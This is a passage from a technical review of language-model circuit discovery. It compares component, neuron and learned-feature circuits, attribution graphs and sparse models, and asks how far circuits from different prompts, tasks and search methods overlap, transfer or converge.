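- **Consistency.** Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 are in the task's circuit, reuse is 87.5%.
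- **Specificity.** The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is.

They scored units with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both multiply a change in activation by a gradient, but RelP computes the gradient as if attention weights, normalisation scales and nonlinear functions were fixed multipliers.

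| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. Replacing the ablated units with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

The size of an MLP layer explains much of this. In Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG's circuit for a single prompt has 24 components, which on average include 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for addition include all 28 MLP layers. Ablating such a circuit removes most or all of the model's MLP computation, which would damage almost any task. Any two circuits that each contain at least 20 of the same 26 layers must also share at least 14 of them.

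The researchers also compared the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components. The random set can't match exactly when a circuit contains most of the MLP layers, because too few remain outside the circuit.

Prompts for the same task share some important neurons, even though neuron reuse is low. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons per prompt, while a task's circuit averages 2,242 shared neurons, less than 1% of the total. Removing these shared neurons reduced accuracy to zero on addition and by 55–72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neurons reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26–31%.

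The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often selected different components. Overlap is the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct parts across both. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed a component circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the overlap between methods was 0.16.

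All of these are node-level circuits. Two tasks could use the same MLP layers through different connections, so the study doesn't show that edge-level circuits lack specificity.

### Learned features

Many researchers turned away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers other units. It is a separate network trained to rewrite an internal vector *x* as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

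*x* = Σₖ *f*ₖ × *d*ₖ + error

Each direction *d*ₖ is called a feature, and *f*ₖ is its activation. The error is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. In a feature circuit, the nodes are features, often at particular token positions, and the connections are estimates of how much one feature's activation affects a later one. Researchers can also include the error as a node.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its experiments in Gemma-2-2B with SAE features. The table shows EAP-IG results averaged over the six tasks, with the gap given as a share of each task's normal accuracy.

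| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse | Specificity gap | Units in a task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 234 | 91–100% (range) | −0.2% | – |
| Neuron | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE feature | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Features behaved much like neurons. Feature circuits were a tenth the size of neuron circuits, but the selection rule may account for most of that difference. The researchers took the top 10% of all neurons, but only the top 10% of the features whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. About 10,700 to 31,100 features differed per prompt, so the feature circuits started out 8 to 22 times smaller.

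The IOI results show that a task can have a mechanism that no shared list of small units captures. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by prompt. An attention head, by contrast, can copy "Mary" on one prompt and "Alice" on another, so it can belong to the circuit for both.

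### Attribution graphs

SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that each feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the layer's output from its input using a small number of active features.

The attribution graphs that Anthropic (2025) introduced use cross-layer transcoders. Each of their features reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These transcoders take the place of the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model. To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers also do the following:

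1. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values they have in the original model.
2. They add an error term wherever the transcoders get an MLP output wrong, so that the replacement model's output on this prompt matches the original exactly.
3. They draw a node for each active feature at each position, each input token, each error term and each likely output token.
4. They give each connection a weight, which is the amount the sender adds to the receiver's input on this prompt.

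With everything else frozen, the contributions to a feature's input add up exactly. But the graph can't explain why a head attends where it does, because the attention weights are fixed. It also leaves out inactive features, so it can miss backups. In the earlier OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), the ReLU unit outputs 0 when A and B are both 1. The graph would then omit that unit and both inputs, even though the output depends on at least one input being on.

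An attribution graph is an exact account of a substitute model on one prompt, and a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test this hypothesis by changing features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One case was a question that requires getting from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital, Austin.

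### The case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neuron circuits can be as small as circuits of SAE features. The researchers tested subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked neurons using 300 pairs of prompts per task and replaced the activations of all but the top neurons with their averages. Keeping about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on new prompts, and removing those 200 did almost as much damage as removing every neuron. The circuit graph had only neurons as nodes, so the attention heads kept running, much as the MLP layers did in the original IOI test.

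Two changes made these circuits smaller than earlier ones. The first was to use the MLP layer's hidden activations as neurons. Previous comparisons had used the entries of the layer's output vector, and circuits built from these needed about 100 times as many units. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden activation separately, which favors hidden activations as units of computation, but each output entry can mix contributions from all of them. The second change, scoring neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients, closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

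The connections were less sparse. The researchers ranked the connections among the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. A set of 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 connections. If the two tests are otherwise alike, keeping all the connections among a well-chosen 200 neurons works better than keeping five times as many top-ranked connections. The ranking of neurons is apparently much better than the ranking of connections.

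The researchers also reproduced the Dallas example in the chat version of the same Llama model. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. On most of 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These are good tests of what the chosen neurons do, but they don't show what the other 234 do.

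Several more papers argued for using neurons as the units of circuits in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that this definition of a single meaning is too loose.

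Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs make more sense when their outputs are considered too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a Llama neuron that responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so circuits may be large even when their neurons are easy to interpret.

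The number of neurons a model needs also depends on its size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token in a model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks raised the model's loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on loss. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. These experiments count all the neurons a model needs to predict a token, so they don't give the size of a circuit for one task.

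### Models trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a model whose parts form small circuits. In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero. A node is a single neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value, or one place where a component reads from or writes to an entry of the residual stream. A connection is a single nonzero weight.

A circuit counted as doing one of the 20 Python tasks if it reached a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. At equal loss, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Part of this reduction comes from the counting method, which was to remove nodes and then count every nonzero weight between the remaining ones. A model with few nonzero weights therefore has an advantage even when the number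 of nodes is the same. The low count is still useful, because it leaves few possible connections to explain once the nodes are listed.

One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and does the task almost perfectly:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
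2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening mark, and the second's as a value to copy its type to the end of the string.

The circuit's two neurons, key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them.

A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, makes the model close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and another applies a threshold to that average. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score on the original prompts, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error that had played no part in finding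 it.

Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study existing models, they also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. As with replacement models, a circuit in the sparse model explains the ordinary one only if the translation preserves the computation.

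Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations instead of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active on a token. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% of its normal probability with all other neurons set to zero. Removing those 11 neurons reduced the probability to 20% of normal. They found circuits for 15 more prompts, with a median of 12 neurons, and 14 of these circuits reached 95% with no more than 50 neurons. Each circuit explains one prediction, which is easier than explaining a whole task.

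Learned features can also be checked against the known units of this model. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its layers and compared their learned directions with the vectors that the real neurons write. The average similarity to the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. This result favours transcoders, but even under these ideal conditions, the nodes of a feature circuit would only approximate the model's real units.

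### One decision for every token position

A component can also be divided by token position. In the IOI circuit, previous token head 4.11 has a role at "went", the word after the first "John". Automated searches usually keep or remove a connection, such as one from 4.11, at all positions in the prompt together.

They also have to combine each connection's scores across positions, usually by adding them up. An invented example shows what can go wrong:

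| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The sum ranks R first because its small effects add up, and P last because its effects cancel. Ranking by the largest effect puts P first and R last. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Ranking by the largest effect instead of the total changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when only the prompts changed. The consistency study also summed scores over positions, so both problems could have affected its circuits.

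When each position has its own nodes, the graph must also include connections between positions, which run through the attention heads. To score a connection, the researchers replace a single query, key or value with its corrupted version, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change in output by the gradient.

On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Only about a factor of 12 of this reduction comes from counting, because an ordinary circuit has to include each connection at all of the prompt's roughly 12 positions. Choosing positions separately must therefore also have led to a better selection of connections.

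Positions are easy to compare when every prompt has the same length. When lengths vary, the researchers divided the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They called a list of spans a schema and had a language model write some of the schemas. The choice of spans affected the results. On the greater-than task, one schema put all four digits of the starting year in a single span. Its small circuits were less faithful than those from schemas that separated the last two digits, which the model has to compare.

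The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. If a schema for IOI labelled the names "right name" and "repeated name", the ABBA and BABA prompts would need separate circuits.

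## Comparing circuits from different prompts, tasks and methods

Researchers compare circuits to find out whether a model handles two tasks, or two kinds of prompt, in the same way. They also compare circuits that different search methods find for one task. There are three main ways to do this:

- **Shared parts.** The researcher measures the overlap between the two circuits' components or connections.
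- **Shared performance.** The researcher tests each circuit on the other's prompts. A circuit transfers if it also works there.
- **Interchangeable internal values.** The researcher takes a value from a run on one kind of prompt and writes it into a run on the other kind. If the model then gives the first prompt's answer, its later layers read both values in the same way.

A transfer test carries over only a circuit's list of connections from one task to another. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) point out in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that when a circuit from task A runs on task B, both the clean and the corrupted values come from B's prompts.

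### Same components, different connections

Two circuits can share every component and still have few connections in common.

| Circuit | Connections |
|---|---|
| Chain | input → A, A → B, B → C, C → output |
| Parallel | input → A, input → B, input → C, A → output, B → output, C → output |

Both circuits use all three components, so they look identical if we compare only their components (100% overlap). But they share only two of eight distinct connections, input → A and C → output, an overlap of 25%. In the chain, each component works on the previous one's result. In the parallel circuit, the three components work independently and the model adds up their outputs.

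### What counts as a high overlap

Some overlap arises by chance. If two circuits each contain a random share *p* of a model's connections, their expected overlap is about *p* / (2 − *p*). That is 0.026 for circuits with 5% of the connections, 0.33 for 50% and 0.82 for 90%. Component circuits that contain most of a model's MLP layers therefore overlap heavily whatever the tasks, as they did in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Unequal sizes limit overlap. A circuit with 100 connections can overlap by at most 0.25 with one that has 400, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

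Searches also vary from run to run. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched separately on two halves of the same data and found circuits with an average overlap of only about 0.58. With that method, an overlap of 0.55 between two kinds of prompt is close to the highest one could expect, so it is weak evidence that their circuits differ. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline. In Gemma-3-12B, circuits for any two text-judging tasks shared about half or more of their components, and circuits found on two halves of one task's data overlapped at least as much.

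Sun compares rankings of all the connections, which avoids having to choose which ones are in the circuit. Sun gave Gemma-2-2B 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. When Sun counted two kinds as equivalent if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, the problems fell into about five families, such as those with a longer first number. With a threshold of 0.4 there was one family, and as the threshold approached 1 every kind became its own family. The number of "different circuits" therefore depends on the threshold. Comparing rankings of all connections also gives weight to the many that hardly matter, as Hanna and colleagues noted when they compared rankings from different search methods.

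### Overlap is no substitute for faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested how well the overlap between circuits predicts transfer across nine tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They measured the overlap between every pair of circuits, then ran each circuit on every other task and divided its score by the score of that task's own circuit.

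Overall, the two measures agreed well. Transfer had a correlation of 0.86 with component overlap and 0.83 with connection overlap. Much of this agreement comes from easy cases, though. Circuits with almost nothing in common don't transfer, and nearly identical ones do. In between, overlap was a poor guide:

| Pair of tasks | Component overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of greater-than (prices and number sequences) | 0.64 | High both ways |
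| Naming a word's category, and naming a capital's country | 0.58 | 0.61 one way, 0.20 the other |

Overlap between two circuits is the same in both directions, so even with better statistics it can't predict the two different transfer scores in the second row. The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

Hanna and colleagues also point out that transfer depends on which parts overlap. The connection from the model's input to the first MLP layer is often essential, but a count of shared connections treats it the same as any other. They suggest weighting each connection by its importance score, which would require researchers to publish these scores. Until then, they recommend measuring transfer directly.

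### One copying task, 75 circuits

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits necessarily implement different mechanisms. They used the copying task described earlier, in which the model has to continue a repeated string of random words. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common.

They sorted words into four bands by how often each appears in the models' training text, with 703 words per band and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew on all four bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

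The table shows the average overlap between circuits and the result of a second test. In that test, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
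| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band in every model. The differences were statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which connections ACDC keeps. But they were much smaller than the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, two searches on the same band had an overlap of only 0.385.

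The added connections helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own band. If they had carried out a special procedure for rare words, they should have helped common words much less. The same number of random connections added only 1–3 points.

This test may not isolate the connections unique to one band. Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as those found in only one condition, but in every model, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the shared core and that band's full circuit. We would expect this if the added set included everything in the circuit outside the core, even connections that several bands share. In that case, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well.

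Other results suggest that those unique connections matter little. About 90% of them appeared in only one of the three searches on their own band, and by themselves they gave an accuracy of 0%. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the circuit's own band. It disappeared when the researchers replaced removed parts with zeros, so they conclude that it came from the replacement values. This is convincing for the 160M model, where the added connections still gained 13 points on every band. The three larger models barely worked with zeros, so the test was unlikely to reveal an advantage there.

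Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words got 92% of prompts with more common words right, but circuits from the more common bands got only 72% of prompts with rarer words right. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. Uneven transfer like this is weak evidence of a separate mechanism, since a smaller circuit may simply lack some of the parts that harder prompts need.

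The comparison was repeated with EAP-IG, which selected quite different connections from ACDC. A circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 4.6 points, and in some settings it did better on the other bands.

### Swapping internal values between bands

Makou and colleagues also compared internal values. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, then checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer (for example, "lichen" instead of "table").

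In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied values at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

This result shows that the model represents its answers in a common form, but not that it finds them by the same steps. The figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in two of these models and close to the last in the other two. By then the residual stream largely contains the finished answer, so two prompts could pass the test even if the model reached their answers in entirely different ways.

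### Would the tests detect a real difference?

Failing to find separate mechanisms means little if the tests can't detect them, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known routes. One cue at the start of the prompt signalled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, as in the main experiment, and another signalled that it should ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised.

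Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used ablation to check the routes. In six of the seven, removing the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, and removing the MLP layers there did the reverse. The researchers then ran the full procedure on these six models.

| | Same route | Different routes |
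|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 (0.14 expected from size alone) |
| Transfer | Almost perfect | None |

The connections specific to one route slightly lowered accuracy on the other (the ratio of gains was −6%). The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they use different groups of components. But this control is easy because its two rules share almost nothing, so it doesn't show that the tests would find two subtly different mechanisms in a large pretrained model.

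A second task, subject–verb agreement, gave similar results. Across 75 more circuits, those from different bands overlapped about as much as those from repeated searches, and the ratio of gains was 94–99%. The 410M model was the only one whose circuits did reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 points. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the uneven transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the view that the unevenness on the copying task was related to circuit size.

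The study covers one family of models and one kind of variation in the prompts. ACDC doesn't separate token positions, so the circuits would also transfer if the model used the same connection at different positions for rare and common words, even though the computations would differ.

### Variants that don't transfer

Rai and colleagues changed more than the words and found much less transfer. They tested 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, entity binding, a model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of them. Variants differed in features such as the number of boxes, the position of the right answer, the word order, or whether letters replaced names.

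For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections, then compared variants in pairs. A transfer from one variant to another failed if the first variant's circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
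| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. This is consistent with the word-frequency study, because its copying task closely resembles the repeated sequences here, and all nine repeated-sequence pairs transferred both ways. Models may well have one main way to continue a repeated sequence and several ways to keep track of boxes.

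The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for last-box questions scored 0.93. The last-box circuit also did well on first-box questions. Rai and colleagues say one mechanism might contain the other, or the two might partly overlap.

They regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs compare IOI with names to IOI with labels such as "Person X", one in each model. In GPT-2, the two circuits fell short by 27 and 13 percentage points, with a noise margin of 4. But three of the seven exceeded the margin only narrowly in one direction, for example with a shortfall of 5.9 points against a margin of 5.3.

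The margin is also too small for this purpose. Rai and colleagues estimated it by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so it leaves out the variation between searches. A second search on the same variant might have returned a circuit that scored several points higher or lower. With a wider margin, the large failures would probably still count as failures, but the narrow ones might not.

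The rule counts only shortfalls, so it may miss other differences. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, compared with 1.11 for the two-box circuit. The rule counts this as a successful transfer, although the eight-box circuit's preference for the right answer was nearly twice as strong as the full model's.

Scores can also become unstable when the clean and corrupted prompts give similar results, because the formula then divides by a small number. Kisako and colleagues warn about this, and Rai and colleagues excluded one pair, with a noise margin of about 122 points, because of it.

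Overlap would not have predicted which pairs transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

### A faithful circuit for two tasks at once

Successful transfer doesn't prove that two tasks share a mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama, with every circuit limited to 5% of the connections:

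| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. It seems to combine the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither.

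With EAP-IG, mixed circuits worked at least moderately well on both tasks for all ten combinations of tasks and models. Results were less consistent with EAP, whose mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

A circuit for one task could be a mixture in the same way if the model handles some prompts differently from the rest. Search methods hide this because they average each connection's score over all the prompts. Rai and colleagues propose scoring every connection on each prompt separately, grouping prompts with similar patterns of important connections, and searching for one circuit per group.

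When the data contained two tasks, every group contained prompts from only one of them. The method also did well on the seven pairs that had failed both ways. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% for random groups. Different groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven cases, compared with two for random groups. A fifth case showed a weaker pattern. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it is most useful for finding large differences.

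### A circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, go further and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs one normal run of the model and no corrupted prompt:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the score of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, split what it receives into signals. A signal is one earlier component's output along one direction that the head's query or key responds to.
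3. Remove the most important signals until the head no longer attends strongly to the token in question. The removed signals become connections in the circuit.
4. Repeat this for the heads that sent those signals.

Each connection records both the components it joins and the direction that carried the information, so two prompts can use the same pair of heads but have different connections if the directions differ.

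Franco and colleagues grouped the IOI circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into those for ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first, and those for BABA prompts, where it comes second. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups that corresponded to the wording of the sentence.

In GPT-2, name mover head 9.9 copies the right name on both BABA and ABBA prompts but receives very different signals. On a BABA prompt such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses that mark to find the name. On ABBA prompts, the right name isn't second, and 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Comparing only the circuits' components would miss this difference because 9.9 has the same function in both.

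The descriptions of the signals are tentative because one language model wrote them and another judged them. In GPT-2, 63% of signals had a description that passed a statistical test. ACC++ traces only what determines attention and doesn't follow signals back through the MLP layers that produce some of them.

Rai and colleagues also tested circuits for the same two name orders in GPT-2. Their ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scored 0.85. But the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. This one-way transfer is consistent with either two different mechanisms or one circuit that contains most of the other.

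Franco and colleagues traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. They used many of the same components across languages, but some signals were specific to one language.

### Telling a different mechanism from a different selection

If a search finds different connections for two kinds of prompt, the researcher can repeat the search on each kind and test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. Failures on the other kind of prompt are evidence of different mechanisms only if they are clearly larger than the failures between repeated searches on the same kind. The circuits should also fail in both directions and be similar in size, because a small circuit can fail on harder prompts if it has too few connections. Makou and colleagues compared repeated searches in this way. Rai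 and colleagues did not, but the largest failures they found in both directions are hard to attribute to chance variation between searches.

The prompts need controls too. Kisako and colleagues compared circuits for arithmetic and language tasks in five models. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the circuit for the same calculation written in words, but different from the circuit for spelling out the expression without calculating it. The circuits therefore depend more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

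The most direct evidence comes from an intervention that doesn't depend on the search. In the two-route models, removing one group of components damaged copying but not memory, and removing another damaged memory but not copying. A difference in what ACDC happened to keep couldn't produce that result. To test whether a circuit that works on two tasks is a mixture of the single-task circuits, one could similarly cut the connections that came from only one of them and check whether only that task suffers. For head 9.9, one could remove the "second item" signal and check whether the model still does well on ABBA prompts but fails on BABA ones.

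## Whether a task has one circuit

Researchers who write about "the IOI circuit" assume that the task has one circuit to find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues call this the functional anisotropy hypothesis and argue that it is false. They point out that common ways of grading search methods rely on it too. Measuring a circuit's overlap with the "true" one makes sense only if there is a true one, and rewarding the smallest circuit presumes that shrinking it leads towards an essential core. The assumption combines three claims:

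1. The model normally does the task through one mechanism in a small part of its graph.
2. Only that part can pass the tests for a good circuit.
3. A good search will find that part, so repeated searches will agree.

Repeated searches could find different circuits even if the model had only one mechanism. The search might be unreliable, or the tests might accept circuits that the model doesn't use.

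### Searches that return different circuits

None of the major search methods returns the same IOI circuit every time. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated searches in GPT-2 small while changing only details that shouldn't matter. For ACDC they varied the order of the heads within each layer, and for Edge Pruning they varied the random seed.

| Search | Average connections | In every circuit | In at least one |
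|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, corrupted values | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, task-specific loss | 320 | 35 | 644 |

EAP has no random element, but it found different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts. The circuits overlapped less as they kept more connections.

Edge Pruning's circuits overlapped much more when the search had to match the model's whole output distribution. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.34, compared with 0.06 when the search used the task-specific loss. Chen, Jin and colleagues attribute the higher overlap to connections that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. The overlap may also be higher because fewer circuits can meet a stricter criterion.

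Searches that average scores over prompts also depend on which prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much each connection's score varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. When they cut the connection and measured the effect, the standard deviation was often about half the average. EAP's approximate scores were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the average.

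They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each data set, drawing prompts at random from the original set with repeats allowed. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The overlap was 0.79 with new prompts of the same kind and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

These results show that the searches are unstable, but many of the circuits they found matched the model poorly. The circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits found under various settings had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Finding two circuits that both fail at a task isn't evidence that the task has two circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard say they would expect instability if several circuits were equally valid, but that noise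 from small samples or rough estimates could also cause it.

### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Better evidence would be a pair of different circuits that both work. Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for such pairs with DiscoGP, which trains a switch for each connection and sets the removed ones to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its connections:

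overlap penalty = λₒ × (sum of σ(*l*ₑ) over connections already used) / (all connections in the model)

On IOI, this gave circuit A, with 1,158 connections, and circuit B, with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and docstrings, gave pairs with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

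The two IOI circuits share roughly twice as many connections as the 46 or so expected from two random sets of the same sizes, though Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. The circuits' components overlapped by 64%, but this means little because each circuit used about 70% of the components. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%, far above chance.

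In 20 IOI searches, only 20 connections appeared every time without the penalty, and only 11 with it. The circuits averaged more than 900 connections and at least 99.5% accuracy. This is a strict count, since a connection found in 90% of searches would have only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Still, 20 random sets of this size would almost never all share even one connection.

The model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time when everything except the 11 connections common to the penalised searches was set to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the searches don't converge on a common core.

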